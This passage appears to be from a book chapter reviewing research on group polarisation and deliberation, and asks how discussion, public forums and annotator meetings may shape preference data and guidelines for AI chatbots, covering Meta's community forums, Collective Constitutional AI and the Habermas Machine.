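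In *The Law of Group Polarization*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) reports that 12 of the 13 groups shifted this way. Private opinions moved less. Afterwards, 39% were riskier than before, 16% were more cautious and 45% hadn't changed.

Other researchers repeated the result and called it the "risky shift", but then found dilemmas on which discussion made groups more cautious, such as whether to marry, or whether to board a plane with severe stomach pain. In Stoner's data, the largest shifts came on dilemmas where people already leaned strongly towards risk, and groups that started near the middle hardly moved. So discussion moved groups further in the direction they already leaned, whether that was towards risk or caution.

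In 1969, the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that the same thing happens with political attitudes, and named it group polarisation. They had French students discuss statements about President de Gaulle, whom the students mildly approved of, and about Americans, whom they mildly disliked. *Group-Induced Extremization*, a 1973 review by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, collected the average scores from this and similar experiments.

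| Participants and topic | Scale | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| French students on de Gaulle | −3 to +3 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| French students on Americans | −3 to +3 | −0.61 | −1.09 |
| More prejudiced students on race relations | −9 to +9 | −1.10 | −3.01 |
| Less prejudiced students on race relations | −9 to +9 | 2.94 | 3.41 |

The last two rows come from a study by David Myers and George Bishop, who sorted high-school students by prejudice and had students with similar levels talk among themselves. The gap between the two averages grew from 4.04 points to 6.42. That is the largest change in the table, and the others are small. After discussion, the French students' opinion of Americans was only about one point below neutral.

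This pattern is a statistical regularity with plenty of exceptions, though Sunstein called it a "law". He also predicted that a group that met repeatedly would end up more extreme than any member was at the start, but he knew of no study that had tested this.

### A polarised group of milder people

A group's average can become more extreme while its members become less extreme on average. Lamm and colleagues give an example with four people, who could be annotators rating their support for answer B on a scale from −5 to +5. They start at +5, +2, +1 and −2, an average of 1.5. After a discussion, the person at −2 moves to 0 and the others don't move. The group has polarised, because its average has risen to 2, but the members' average distance from neutral has fallen from 2.5 to 2.

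Lamm and colleagues argue that much of the early evidence of polarisation shows dissenters joining the majority. Data from 1966 showed no increase in how extreme individuals were, but another researcher's analysis found that the group averages had become more extreme. A 1971 experiment by Myers and Bishop did find that individuals became more extreme. It used only topics on which the students already clearly leaned one way, so there were few dissenters to win over.

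The two kinds of movement have different effects on preference data. If annotators who mildly support B start to support it strongly, they will still click on B, so the data will change only if they also rate how much better B is. If the one opponent in a group of four switches to B, the share of the group's clicks for B rises from 75% to 100%.

### Boulder and Colorado Springs

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie, 2006) reports the best-known political experiment on like-minded groups. The researchers recruited 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Participants met in ten groups, usually of about six people, and talked only with others from their own city. They discussed whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming, whether employers should practise affirmative action, and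 whether same-sex couples should be able to enter civil unions. Each person recorded an opinion privately before and after a discussion in which the group tried to agree on a position.

Liberals became more liberal on all three questions and conservatives became more conservative, so the gap between the cities widened. Opinions within each group also became more alike. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that both changes appeared even in the anonymous answers, so participants weren't just going along with the group to avoid conflict.

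The average moved outward while the spread shrank, which suggests that people who started nearer the middle moved further outward, on average, than those already near the end of the scale. If everyone had moved by the same amount, the spread would have stayed the same. This fits Lamm and colleagues' account of dissenters joining the majority. Some of the narrowing may also come from the scale itself, because a person who starts at the top can't go any higher. This limit can make a committed group's shift look smaller than it was and its members look more united than they are.

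The experiment was also small. Members of a group hear the same arguments, so their changes of mind aren't independent, and the experiment amounted to ten discussions rather than 63 separate tests. One persuasive speaker could have moved a tenth of the sample. The researchers didn't include groups that mixed the two cities, or people who answered twice without talking. Without that second comparison, perhaps an afternoon of thinking about politics would have strengthened people's opinions anyway.

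Laboratory studies make that explanation less likely. Lamm and colleagues cite three experiments in which some participants answered twice with no discussion in between, and their answers didn't shift. Regression to the mean doesn't explain the results either, because people chosen for their strong views tend to give slightly milder answers the second time, which would make polarisation look smaller.

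American appeals courts offer a rough version of the missing comparison with mixed groups, because three judges decide each case and the political make-up of panels varies. Schkade and Sunstein found in 2003 that a judge appointed by a Republican president voted far more conservatively alongside two other Republican appointees than on a panel with at least one Democratic appointee. Democratic appointees voted more liberally when they sat only with each other. But a judge may compromise with a colleague without being persuaded, so these votes may not reflect private opinions.

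### Juries that only went up

Under group polarisation, a jury inclined to be lenient would become more lenient. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) tested this in *Deliberating about Dollars* with more than 500 mock juries, made up of over 3,000 people eligible for jury service. The juries considered punitive damages, which a company must pay as a punishment on top of compensating the victim. Jurors gave their own judgements before deliberating.

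When juries rated how severely to punish the company on a numerical scale, they polarised as expected, with high ratings rising and low ratings falling. When they chose an amount in dollars, even low awards went up. The only juries that did not raise their awards were those whose members wanted to award nothing.

The researchers attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry". A juror who wants a larger award can say that the jury needs to send a message, but a juror who wants a smaller one has no equally good argument. In a follow-up with law students at the University of Chicago, a substantial majority agreed that it was easier to argue for the higher figure.

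Part of the increase could come from simple averaging. The researchers compared each jury's award with that of its median juror, but a few very large figures can pull an average well above the median. Sunstein gives the example of a jury whose members' preferred awards have an average of $1.5 million and a median of $1 million. If those jurors settled on the average, they would appear to have become harsher. Averaging can't explain the whole increase, because juries often awarded at least as much as their most severe member had wanted. But the comparison with the median probably exaggerates the effect of discussion.

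The experiment shows that the same kind of discussion can produce different shifts depending on how people have to answer, and that discussion can push a group in one direction wherever it starts. This might happen with safety raters if it's easier to argue for caution than for answering a risky question. A group of permissive raters could then become stricter after talking, although the theory of group polarisation predicts that they would become more permissive.

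### Arguments, comparison and confidence

Conformity alone can't explain polarisation, because people who only wanted to fit in would move towards the group's average and the average would stay where it was. Psychologists have mostly defended two other explanations.

Persuasive-arguments theory starts from the arguments members bring. Suppose five annotators all lean towards answer B, and each can think of three arguments for legalising assisted dying and one against. They haven't all thought of the same ones, so by the end of the discussion everyone may have heard six arguments for and two against. Most of what each annotator learns favours the side they were already on. When Myers and Bishop counted the arguments in their 1971 discussions, 76% favoured the side that most students already preferred, and groups with more one-sided discussions shifted further.

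In this example the ratio of arguments is still three to one, so someone who gave every argument equal weight and took the average wouldn't change their view. *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts* (1984) reports an experiment in which both the number of arguments and their persuasiveness affected the shift. A version of the theory based on weighted averages was incomplete because it ignored the number of arguments. Six good reasons seem to sway people more than three, even when the number of objections has also doubled.

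The other explanation, social comparison, is that many people think of themselves as a little bolder or more compassionate than average, and change their position when they find that they aren't. An annotator who rates support for assisted dying at +2 may assume that this is unusually sympathetic, discover that the others are at +2 and +3, and move to +4. People do shift when they learn what others think without hearing any reasons, although the shift is about half as large as after a discussion. This doesn't prove that they care about their image, because they may take other people's opinions as evidence about the right answer. People also shift when they hear arguments without learning where anyone stands, which social comparison has trouble explaining.

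Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein tested a case in which the two theories predict opposite results. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports their two experiments with 455 undergraduates, in groups split evenly between two opposing camps. Social comparison, they argued, should drive the camps apart, as members of each try to be better examples of their own side. Persuasive-arguments theory predicts that the camps will move closer, because each hears reasons it hadn't considered. The camps moved much closer. The groups also showed the usual polarisation, but it was small by comparison.

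The camps converged most on obscure facts, such as the population of the United States in 1900, and least on well-known public controversies such as capital punishment. This also fits the theory, because people who have already heard every argument have little to learn from a discussion. But it makes the Colorado results harder to explain, because people's views shifted even though affirmative action and same-sex unions were well-known issues. Either the participants knew fewer of the arguments than we might expect, or something besides new arguments changed their views.

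Burnstein and Vinokur maintained that arguments were a sufficient explanation. Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron replied in 1977 that social comparison gives people the motive to shift and arguments make the shift easier. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* disputes that view. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis, which combined experiments from both camps, largely settled the matter. He concluded that both processes occur, often together, and that arguments tend to have the larger effect. Arguments matter more on questions of fact, and comparison more on questions of value. If that holds for annotators, a group discussing what Oregon's assisted-dying law says should respond mainly to evidence, while a group discussing whether the law is just should pay more attention to what the other members think.

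Sunstein mentions a third possibility, that agreement can make people more confident, and confident people may be more willing to take a strong position. Relatedly, Brauer (1995) found that people's attitudes became more extreme when they repeated their own views in a discussion.

A sense of belonging to the group can also increase polarisation. Sunstein describes an experiment in which some students sat together and others communicated by computer from separate rooms. The researchers told some students that they were taking part as members of a group and others that they were taking part as individuals. Polarisation was greatest among students in separate rooms who thought of themselves as a group, and least among those in separate rooms who thought of themselves as individuals. Keeping people apart therefore doesn't reliably prevent polarisation.

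Groups outside the laboratory can also polarise because dissenters leave. If five annotators rate answer B at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the two least enthusiastic quit, the average rises from 2 to 3 although nobody has changed their mind. Departures can't produce the shift in an experiment where the same people answer before and after discussion. They could produce one on an annotation project, since at least one crowd worker told Hettiachchi and colleagues that he abandoned tasks that clashed with his values. A developer comparing a project's January and June averages would need to check that the same people were still there.

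Asking annotators whether a discussion influenced them would be a poor substitute for measuring their views beforehand. In a 2013 study by Jessica Keating and colleagues, people who shared a political outlook discussed how Barack Obama and George W. Bush compared as presidents. They underestimated how much the discussion had changed their views, because they misremembered what they had thought before.

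### Sacrificing one to save five

Most of these experiments concern risk or politics, but Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami studied moral dilemmas in *Many Heads Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2022). In these dilemmas, someone can break a moral rule, for example by harming one person, to benefit a larger number. Approving of this is a utilitarian judgement. Participants judged the dilemmas privately, then together in groups of four or five, and then privately again.

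The groups' joint judgements were more utilitarian than the private ones their members gave before and after the discussion. The researchers suggest that deciding together eases the emotional burden of approving something that feels wrong. In a second experiment, conducted online, participants' anxiety fell during the discussion and stayed lower afterwards. That fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, since people may also relax as they get used to the task.

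This isn't quite group polarisation, which should have made a group that leaned against sacrificing anyone more opposed to it. The groups tended instead to become more utilitarian, much as the juries tended to move towards larger awards. The shift was also stronger in the joint verdict than in the private answers that followed, so a developer who asks annotators to agree on one label could get a more utilitarian dataset than one who lets them talk and then asks each one separately.

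### Could the group have learned something?

A group may move after discussion because it heard good arguments, as often happens on factual questions. If one annotator has read Oregon's law and the others haven't, the others should change their answers. Sunstein notes that groups tend to move towards a member who knows the right answer.

"Extreme" also has a narrow meaning in these experiments. Sunstein (2000) explains in *Deliberative Trouble?* that researchers measure it only by the scale they give participants, not by any standard of what is reasonable. If most adults in a country strongly support legal assisted dying, annotators who move from +2 to +4 in support of it have polarised but have also moved closer to public opinion, so polarisation would reduce drift.

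Still, people in a like-minded group should allow for hearing a lopsided selection of arguments. An annotator in a room full of supporters of legalisation can expect to hear more reasons for it than against it, whichever side has the better case. Each argument may deserve some weight, but the number of arguments mostly reflects who is in the room. Repetition deserves even less weight. Brauer's finding counts against the view that the whole shift comes from learning, because people who repeat their own opinion haven't given themselves any new evidence.

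Mixed groups tend to give the least weight to members with low status, so Sunstein defends some discussion among like-minded people, despite the risk of extremism, as a way for neglected views to develop. Disabled people who oppose assisted dying, for example, might need to talk among themselves before they could put their objection in a form that others would take seriously. Their average rating would probably move further against legalisation as they talked, and nobody could tell from the ratings alone whether they had found a better argument or only heard the old one more often.

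## What happens when mixed groups deliberate about AI behaviour?

Disabled opponents of assisted dying who talk only among themselves will mostly hear arguments they already accept. A deliberative poll exposes people to opposing arguments. Its organisers survey a representative sample of the public, brief participants on both sides of the issue, moderate their discussions in small mixed groups, and then ask the same questions again. Meta, which owns Facebook, has used this format to find out how thousands of people think chatbots should behave.

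### How a deliberative poll works

In the Colorado experiment, people talked only with others from their own politically lopsided city, and each group tried to agree on a position. The deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, differs on both points. *Deliberative Distortions*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, describes the usual design. Organisers draw a random sample and pay people to attend, so that those with little interest in the subject also come. Everyone gets a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. The organisers then assign participants to groups at random, so each group is a small, rough sample of the public. A moderator keeps the discussion going, and between discussions participants question panels of experts. Nobody asks the groups to reach agreement, and the organisers discourage votes and shows of hands.

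Several of these choices could reduce polarisation. The briefing supplies the other side's arguments even if a group leans one way, and without a vote, participants have fewer chances to compare their position with everyone else's.

Unlike the Colorado experiment, some deliberative polls have a control group, whose members answer both surveys but get no briefing and join no discussion.

### What happened in 21 polls

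Luskin and colleagues combined 21 deliberative polls on subjects ranging from health care to foreign policy. Eleven took place in the United States and five in Britain, and sixteen of the 21 were face to face. The polls had 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. The researchers treated each group's views on each issue as a separate case, giving 2,601 group-issue pairs.

Group members' opinions became more alike in 59.5% of these pairs. The group's average moved further in the direction it already leaned in 45.4%, so moderation was slightly more common than polarisation. The average moved towards the initial view of the group's socially advantaged members in 44.7% to 48.5% of pairs, depending on whether "advantaged" meant men, the better educated, the better paid or people who were all three.

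The changes were also small on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation within groups fell by 0.013, and the average view moved 0.022 back towards the midpoint. Individuals did change their views, by an average of 0.203, or about two points on a 0–10 scale. Group averages moved by 0.092, but these movements didn't favour one direction.

Luskin and colleagues take this as a sign that participants weighed the arguments. They reason that social pressure should push most groups the same way, whereas good arguments may move them either way. But random changes of mind would also produce an even split. The groups averaged 15 people. If each person moved by 0.2 in a random direction, the group's average would typically move by about 0.05. So chance could produce a good part of the 0.092, though probably not all of it.

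The results are better evidence against the idea that discussion routinely polarises any group that already leans one way. But the 45.4% figure may be a little low, because the analysis has no control groups to account for regression to the mean.

### Why do other studies disagree?

In *Deliberation and polarization*, Caluwaerts, Bernaerts and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 studies of group discussion, from classroom exercises to citizens' assemblies that met over several weekends. Of the 67 that found an effect, 29 found that discussion increased polarisation and 31 that it reduced polarisation. The results were much more one-sided within particular kinds of study.

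| Kind of study | Number | Found more polarisation | Found less polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups only | 11 | 64% | 27% |
| Mixed groups only | 42 | 26% | 55% |
| With a facilitator | 46 | 24% | 52% |
| Without a facilitator | 25 | 56% | 16% |
| Political science | 39 | 35% | 59% |
| Social psychology | 19 | 58% | 16% |

These figures suggest that mixing people and providing a facilitator both help, but the same studies tend to do both. Political scientists often run long, facilitated discussions with briefings, while psychologists usually put a few people together for a short time, so we can't isolate the effect of a facilitator from the table. Journals may also prefer results that fit their field's expectations, since many political scientists hope that deliberation will bring people together and many psychologists look for polarisation. Caluwaerts and colleagues add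 that facilitators might simply convey what the researchers want to happen.

The studies also differ in how they define polarisation. Of the 53 that examined opinions rather than feelings towards other groups, 27 looked at movement towards one extreme and 19 at division into opposing camps.

The near tie between 29 and 31 studies doesn't mean that discussion has no effect, because the count gives small experiments the same weight as large ones and combines situations in which the effect probably differs. Some researchers argue that even like-minded groups become less extreme if the discussion is properly deliberative. That may be true, but only three of the 11 studies that used solely like-minded groups found less polarisation.

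### Meta's forum on chatbots

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a deliberative poll about generative AI that Meta and Stanford University held in October 2023. Over one weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals by video, in separate events for each country. Software managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet people to talk and intervened if anyone was uncivil. Another 1,108 people formed the control group.

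The participants were less typical of the public than this design suggests. YouGov interviewed 16,344 people, and 5,476 were interested in taking part. About 39% of those invited to deliberate did so, while 74% of those assigned to the control group completed their part. Giving up a weekend takes more commitment than filling in a second survey, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affected their answers. About 60% of the participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education and say they generalise to each country, but those weights can't correct for an unusual interest in chatbots.

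The table shows average support before and after the event, on a scale from 0 to 10. The number in brackets is the participants' change minus the control group's change, and † marks a statistically significant difference.

| A chatbot should… | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use past conversations even if the user isn't told | 5.08 → 4.02 (−1.15†) | 4.14 → 3.23 (−0.46) | 5.04 → 4.34 (−0.49†) | 5.11 → 4.15 (−0.60†) |
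| use past conversations if the user is told and can delete them | 7.95 → 8.27 (+0.57†) | 7.60 → 7.84 (+0.33) | 7.32 → 8.15 (+0.99†) | 6.98 → 7.50 (+0.51†) |
| be as humanlike as possible even if the user isn't told | 3.94 → 3.32 (−0.52†) | 2.76 → 2.07 (−0.19) | 3.20 → 2.78 (−0.23) | 3.30 → 2.76 (−0.42) |
| be as humanlike as possible if the user is told | 6.14 → 6.54 (+0.24) | 5.91 → 5.96 (+0.30) | 5.38 → 6.27 (+0.70†) | 5.56 → 5.66 (−0.30) |
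| be free to give responses some find offensive if the user is told | 6.13 → 5.61 (−0.65†) | 4.86 → 4.72 (−0.15) | 5.41 → 5.35 (−0.23) | 5.31 → 5.50 (+0.33) |

The clearest shift was towards informed consent. Participants in all four countries became more opposed to chatbots using past conversations without telling the user, and more supportive when the user knew and could delete those conversations. They also wanted fewer interruptions, and many preferred occasional reminders that they were talking to a bot. The share of American participants who thought a chatbot should identify itself as a bot in every reply fell from 34% to 19%, and in Spain it fell from 22% to 6%.

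The German results show why the control group matters. Support for humanlike chatbots that don't disclose what they are fell by 0.69 points among participants, but it also fell by 0.50 points in the control group, which hadn't discussed anything, so most of the fall can't be attributed to the discussion. Germany's largest difference from the control group, 1.01 points, was on whether chatbots should get their information mainly from organisations in the user's own country. Participants' support rose by only about half a point, and the rest of the difference came from a fall in the control group.

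Opinions sometimes moved in opposite directions in different countries. Compared with the control groups, Brazilians became less supportive (−0.55) and Spaniards more supportive (+0.49) of chatbots drawing on the perspectives of international organisations even when these conflict with local ones. Germans became more tolerant of letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots, but their average rose only from 3.77 to 4.31, which is still on the opposed side. The German control group started at 4.83, so some of that rise may be regression to the mean.

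### Did the countries polarise?

Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 questions in each of four countries. They found 30 significant differences in 144 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about seven. Two of the 30 were on a question with four fixed options. In 20 of the other 28, a country's participants moved further in the direction they already leaned, and nine of those 20 were in Spain.

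So the clearest country-level changes look more like polarisation than moderation, even though the groups were mixed and the briefing was balanced. The contrast with the 45.4% in the earlier polls is partly due to method. Luskin and colleagues counted every movement in every small group, however slight, whereas these 28 are only the changes large enough to stand out in samples of several hundred people.

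Polarisation of this kind isn't obviously a problem. Spanish participants already favoured deletable chat histories and came to favour them more, perhaps because they had learned more about how chatbots use data. Participants did learn some facts, as the share who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate rose by between 7 and 21 percentage points, depending on the country.

The label can also be misleading when opinion moves away from neutral. Brazilians' average support for using past conversations without telling the user fell from 5.08, just above neutral, to 4.02. This counts as moderation under Luskin and colleagues' definition because the average moved away from the nearer end of the scale, even though it ended much further from neutral.

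*Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer's announcement of the results for Meta, emphasises movement towards consensus and reports that participants' perspectives changed by as much as 20.5%. That figure matches the rise in the share of Germans who could define hallucination, which is a gain in knowledge rather than a change of opinion. The share of a country's participants who supported or opposed a proposal changed by at most about 16 points. Broxmeyer wrote that Meta's teams had been reviewing the results to help plan future work, but didn't name any change to a model.

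### Who changed places?

A group's average opinion can stay the same while many people change their minds. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues looked for such changes in *Beyond Polarization* (2026), using both of the forum's surveys from 1,529 deliberators and 1,094 controls. For each question, they compared pairs of people to see whether the one who was more supportive at the start was still more supportive at the end. This order changed more among deliberators than among controls on 41 of the 44 questions. The spread of opinions widened on only 4 questions among deliberators and 1 among controls.

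Meta's earlier forum, in 2022, had a different result. In it, 6,342 people in 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in the metaverse, the shared virtual spaces that Meta was building. Reshuffling was again greater among deliberators on almost every question (69 of 71), but their dispersion increased on 28 questions, compared with 2 among the 6,101 controls.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that deliberation's effect on dispersion depends on the issue, the arguments people make and their starting opinions. They didn't test which of these explains the difference between the two forums, which also differed in country and in the questions discussed.

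People in the control groups, who answered the same survey twice without deliberating, became more alike on nearly every question, perhaps because some of the extreme answers in the first survey were careless. In 2023, the median fall in variance, a measure of how spread out the answers were, was 9.3% among deliberators and 5.8% among controls. In 2022, it was only 4.0% among deliberators and 6.8% among controls, so the deliberators typically converged less than people who had discussed nothing. The 21 earlier polls had no control groups, so it is unclear how much of their mild convergence came from discussion.

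### Two rooms that polarise while the sample converges

Goyal and colleagues calculated each forum's dispersion figures across everyone who took part, so the figures don't show whether individual rooms polarised. Suppose four annotators in one room rate their support for a proposal at 5, 6, 7 and 8, where 5 is neutral, and four in another room rate it at 6, 7, 8 and 9. After discussion, everyone in the first room settles on 7 and everyone in the second on 8. Both rooms have polarised, since their averages have risen from 6.5 to 7 and from 7.5 to 8. Yet ratings across the whole sample now run only from 7 to 8, instead of from 5 to 9, so a researcher with only the sample-wide figures would see convergence.

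Dispersion across the whole sample can also grow when every group becomes more moderate. If everyone in two groups starts at 7, and one group moves to 6 and the other to 5, both have moderated but the sample is more dispersed. So the wider dispersion on 28 questions in 2022 isn't evidence that discussing them drove people to extremes.

The first example also raises a problem for how Goyal and colleagues interpret reshuffling. They argue that it suggests people reconsidered their views, because simple conformity would pull opinions together without changing their order. That holds if everyone conforms to the same average. But in the example, people conform to their own room's average, and this alone puts the person who began at 8 in the first room below the person who began at 6 in the second. In the actual forums, participants could attend up to four sessions and were randomly assigned to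 a room each time, which would dilute any one room's influence but not necessarily remove it. Countries moving in different directions, as Brazil and Spain did, would also reshuffle a pooled sample.

A third event suggests that what people heard in their own room influenced their views. *Shaping Our Future*, a 2021 deliberation run with 38 American colleges and universities, had 617 participants and covered subjects such as a wealth tax and electing the president by popular vote. Goyal and colleagues had a language model classify 6,232 statements by whether they supported or opposed the proposal being discussed, then compared the rooms. If one room's statements were half a point more supportive than another's on a 0–2 scale, its members' average support typically rose by 0.8 points more on a 0–10 scale. The difference was about 0.6 points among members who said nothing about the proposal.

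The link was stronger in rooms where speakers gave more examples or anecdotes, but its strength was not clearly related to how novel their statements were. Persuasive-arguments theory gives a large role to reasons that people haven't heard before, so this result counts against it, but only weakly, because the estimate for novelty is imprecise and relies on a language model to classify what was new. The event also had no control group, and participants may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then said so in the discussion.

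When the balance of the discussion is held constant, groups that began more supportive gained less support than others. Polarisation would predict that they gain more. But a supportive group would polarise mainly through the balance of its discussion, so a comparison that removes this effect can't settle whether these groups polarised.

### Public votes that reached a model

Participants in the Meta forums talked to one another, but the forums have no documented effect on a model. In two other projects, the public's judgements affected a model or its written guidelines, though the participants never talked to one another.

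The first was Collective Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic trained a model on principles that members of the public had chosen. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 Americans who roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants could vote on existing rules for a chatbot or add their own on Polis, a website where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Anthropic describes Polis as a platform for deliberation, but participants could not reply to one another's statements. They could only vote on them or write new ones for others to vote on.

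Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote. The researchers then favoured statements with high "group-aware consensus", a score that multiplies together the share of each group that agrees, with a small adjustment for statements with few votes. Suppose 90% of one group and 20% of another want the chatbot to take the patient's side on assisted dying, while 65% of each group want it to set out both sides. Ignoring the adjustment, the first rule scores 0.18 (0.9 × 0.2) and the second 0.42. If the groups are the same size, simple averages would be much closer, at 55% and 65%. The method favours statements with support in every group, which works against the chatbot adopting one group's views. It also leaves the chatbot without guidance on questions where the groups can't agree.

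Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on Anthropic's own. The public's model was less biased on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and religion, and did about as well on language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it was more likely to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused. These differences came from both the public's votes and the researchers' decisions about which statements to keep and how to turn them into principles, and the comparison can't separate the two.

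OpenAI ran the second project, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, and ranked four answers to each. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. They explained their rankings in writing but didn't see or discuss anyone else's. OpenAI chose the prompts, and wanted three of the four answers to reflect different realistic opinions about how best to respond.

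OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time and disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. The model might have agreed with people fairly often whatever the document contained.

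Researchers and language models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI reviewed these internally, adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or practicality. It didn't ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant, and it acknowledges that they had little chance to weigh one principle against another. In Coyne's terms, participants supplied evidence while the company kept the authority. *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms in which OpenAI is still investing.

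### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is an AI mediator designed to write a statement that a divided group can endorse. Its process falls somewhere between a vote and a discussion. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, described the system in *Science* in 2024. More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments, including a demographically representative sample who formed a virtual citizens' assembly.

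Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. Members criticise the winning draft, the language model writes revisions, and the group chooses among them. Participants preferred the resulting statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time.

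The voting rule matters here as much as it does in a reward model. If one statement beats every other head to head, the Schulze method always selects it. Of the three answers about assisted dying, it would choose the neutral answer A, which beat both of the others, whereas the Borda count chose B.

Participants often moved towards a shared position without arguing with one another directly. They converged through statements that an AI mediator wrote and selected for their predicted appeal to the group. Participants' ratings helped to train the mediator, but their conclusions were about public policy, and DeepMind didn't use them as rules for an assistant.

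## Do annotators influence one another, and do AI systems influence them?

Annotators usually work alone and can't see what others chose, so group polarisation has little chance to occur while most preference data is being collected. But annotators come across one another's opinions at several points in the job, and they spend much of it reading AI-written text.

### Where annotators meet

The most direct account of annotators changing each other's answers comes from one anonymous worker, among ten people Varsha Bansal interviewed who had rated Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic (*Guardian* article, reproduced in full in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, 2025). The worker used written guidelines to compare pairs of answers, and other raters then judged the same pairs. Raters who disagreed held "consensus meetings", in which,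 the worker said, the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answers. Google told the *Guardian* that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its models, so it isn't clear that these meetings changed what any model learned.

Many meetings between pairs of annotators who disagree could shift the answers of a whole pool, though this isn't group polarisation, because the two people in each meeting have no shared lean to exaggerate. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A about assisted dying and the developer pairs them at random. Both people prefer A in 36% of pairs, both prefer B in 16%, and the other 48% disagree. If each side wins half the arguments, A's share stays at 60%. If A's supporters win 70% of them, perhaps because they are more senior or because A sounds like company policy, A's share rises to about 70% (36 + 0.7 ×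 48). Anyone who checks the data later will find that both people in every pair agree.

Guidelines reach far more people than a meeting does. In April 2025, GlobalLogic's raters received a document that allowed a model to repeat a user's hate speech but not to generate its own. One rater told Bansal that answers that were unacceptable a year earlier had become "perfectly permissible". Google says its policies on hate speech haven't changed. Whether or not they have, a new document can make many raters label answers differently at once, even if their own opinions stay the same.

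Less is publicly known about training and calibration, in which annotators practise until their labels match a standard. Coyne notes that developers can check annotators' labels against one another or against "gold" labels that the designers wrote. An annotator who keeps failing a check against gold labels learns what the designers think, though not necessarily why. One GlobalLogic rater started work after less than a week of training. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, has sections on inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics.

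Annotators who don't know what the client wants have a good reason to ask their colleagues, and some have a place to do so. The annotators for OpenAI's InstructGPT had a chat room. GlobalLogic had internal social channels, and managers deleted posts about working conditions from them, according to a rater quoted by Fortune (2025). Android Authority reports that raters for Google's Gemini used internal chats to voice concerns about a change in their guidelines. These reports show that some raters discuss the job, but not whether they discuss their ratings of particular answers.

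No published study appears to have measured group polarisation in preference annotation. Ordinary preference data contains only the annotator's final choice, so to measure it a researcher would have to collect private ratings before and after a discussion, with a control group.

The researcher would also have to record which way each group leaned on each question, because opposite differences can cancel out when the questions are combined. *Are we chasing ghosts?*, which uses "polarisation" to mean a split between groups of annotators, shows this using simulated data. Men and women disagree about which of two comments is toxic, but the disagreement disappears when their ratings of both comments are combined. In the same way, a group that moved towards legalising assisted dying and away from legalising drugs could have polarised on both questions and still show an average shift of zero.

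### Arguing about questions with one right answer

Discussion can make annotators much more accurate. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which crowd workers pass a test, answer every question alone, and then enter a text chat with someone who gave a different answer. Either person can end the chat if they have agreed or see no point in continuing.

In one task, workers decided whether a sentence was evidence that a person had lived in a particular place. They were judged against detailed official rules, such as that a national official counts as living in her country but a city official doesn't count as living in her city. Discussion raised workers' average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for workers who only read a written argument for the opposite answer and then reconsidered. In a word puzzle with up to ten possible answers, discussion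 raised the accuracy of 12 workers from 66.7% to 98.8%.

The transcripts suggest that workers changed their answers mostly because of arguments. Chen, Bragg and colleagues judged that an argument had convinced the worker in 79% of changed answers in the first task and 55% in the puzzle. In the rest, workers had learned the rules or agreed on what something in the question meant. The main drawback was time, because each discussion in the first task took 225 seconds of workers' time, compared with 14 seconds for reading and reconsidering.

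We can call these changes improvements because both tasks had an answer key. Expert testers confirmed that each puzzle had a single best answer, and the researchers paid workers a bonus if they held that answer at the end of a discussion. There is no answer key when two annotators argue about assisted dying. They might end up agreeing because one had a better argument, because one was bossier, or because both wanted to get on to the next task, and the final labels would look the same in each case.

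Workers cited the rules in 70% of the *Cicero* discussions. A developer could also give annotators a rule about assisted dying, but they would then agree only on what the rule requires.

*Cicero* also pairs only people who disagree, so its results provide little evidence about teams of annotators who all lean the same way at the start.

### Guidelines written by two or three people

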